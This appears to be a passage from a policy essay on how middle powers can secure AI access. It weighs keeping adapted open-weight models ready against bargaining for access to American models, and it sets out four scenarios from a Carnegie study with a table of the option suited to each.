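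A latent country would keep a permanent team to adapt the best open-weight models. It would also maintain good national data and enough chips for serious training, and its ministries would practise switching between suppliers. The proposal follows the example of Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which further trains models such as Llama and Qwen on South-East Asian languages. Under the proposal, governments would also agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, much as NATO members agreed in Article 5 to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

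In June's episode, a team with an open-weight model already installed could have moved its users over within hours or days. A team that had started training a replacement from scratch on 12 June would still have had about 80 days left of a 100-day run when Fable became available again. The useful part of AI latency is therefore the model that is already running. The ability to train a new one matters mainly if a cut-off lasts for months.

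The hardware for a small service need not cost more than a few million dollars, though a national one would cost far more. Ward-Jackson and McBride contrast this with an estimate of $300 billion over a decade for a fully sovereign European set of digital technologies, which would include much more than AI models. They call this unfeasible, but that is too strong. Europe could afford $30 billion a year, which is roughly 0.15 per cent of the EU's GDP, though it is unclear whether the money would buy anything competitive.

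AI latency has two weaknesses that nuclear latency lacks. Chips and downloaded models, unlike Japan's plutonium, soon go out of date, so a latent country has to keep spending to replace them. Its engineers and chips can still do useful work, however. A latent country also depends on others to publish strong model weights, and the strongest published weights currently come from China. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing them, Europeans would keep the models they had but fall further behind every month.

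No open-weight model is yet a full substitute for a model like Mythos. In Epoch AI's cyber tests, the best one was about half a year behind. A bank defending itself against attackers with the newest tools would notice the difference, but hardly anyone would notice it when translating documents or answering citizens' letters.

### Bargaining for access

Most middle powers will probably keep using American models, so they have reason to make a cut-off less likely. Leicht still considers this the best route. He recommends that countries adopt AI quickly, secure formal agreements on access and make American companies depend on them in turn, for example by hosting data centres.

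Bargaining for access to another country's models costs less than building one, but the other side will want something in return. The EU sent a delegation to Washington to arrange talks about frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU's own legislation was not up for negotiation, although the Trump administration dislikes those rules and would surely like to discuss them. The United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced technology asked that trusted partners help set the controls rather than have them imposed.

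Europe may already have given up some of its bargaining power. In late June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and other inputs for AI. They may have had good reasons to join, but it would have been a natural moment to ask for a written promise of access to American models.

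Leicht himself raises the most serious objection, which is that a promise depends on the government that makes it. He describes the present administration as acting on little evidence, personal loyalties and domestic concerns. Neither mutual dependence nor economic self-interest reliably restrains such a government. An agreement could at least require notice before a suspension or let existing users keep an older version, and these terms would be worth having even if Washington could still break them.

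### Which option suits which future?

In the Carnegie study *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026) argue that the choice between building a model and using another country's depends on how AI develops. They set out four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

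In the scenario the study calls "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. American companies find ways to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, the United States holds its lead in chips, and its security agencies restrict the strongest models. A country's best hope may then be a position in the supply chain that makes the US government reluctant to cut it off.

Judging by their names, the other scenarios seem to fit different combinations of progress and gap: "Tiered Access" fits slow progress with a large gap, "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" fits modest progress with a modest gap. Apart from the advice on supply chains, the last column of the table is an inference from the costs and objections above.

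| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Most suitable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Bargain with supply-chain leverage |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Secure an access agreement, and perhaps start a joint project |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adapt each new open-weight model and put it to use quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Rent or download whatever is cheapest, and spend the money on using it well |

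A joint frontier project looks best under Tiered Access, because the benefit is large and the leaders aren't moving too fast to catch. In Chokepoint World, the members would want such a model most but have the least chance of building it. A purely national frontier effort isn't the best option in any of the four scenarios, at least for a middle power, because it is unnecessary when the gap is small and the country probably can't afford to close a large one.

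In December 2026 the world seems closest to Transform or Die. Progress at the frontier is fast and probably accelerating, and good open-weight models follow within months. That could change if the leading companies block distillation or keep more of their best models to themselves. According to the study, the pace of progress and the leader's advantage are connected, because progress that depends on enormous amounts of compute may also widen that advantage.

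Governments have to decide before they know how AI will develop, since a chip industry or a research team takes years to build. The study recommends supply-chain leverage as useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most. That is good advice for the Netherlands or Japan, but Bulgaria has no industry that would give it such leverage and is unlikely to acquire one soon. It can still rent models from more than one company, keep a recent open-weight model on its own machines, and continue to pay the engineers who adapted Gemma to Bulgarian.
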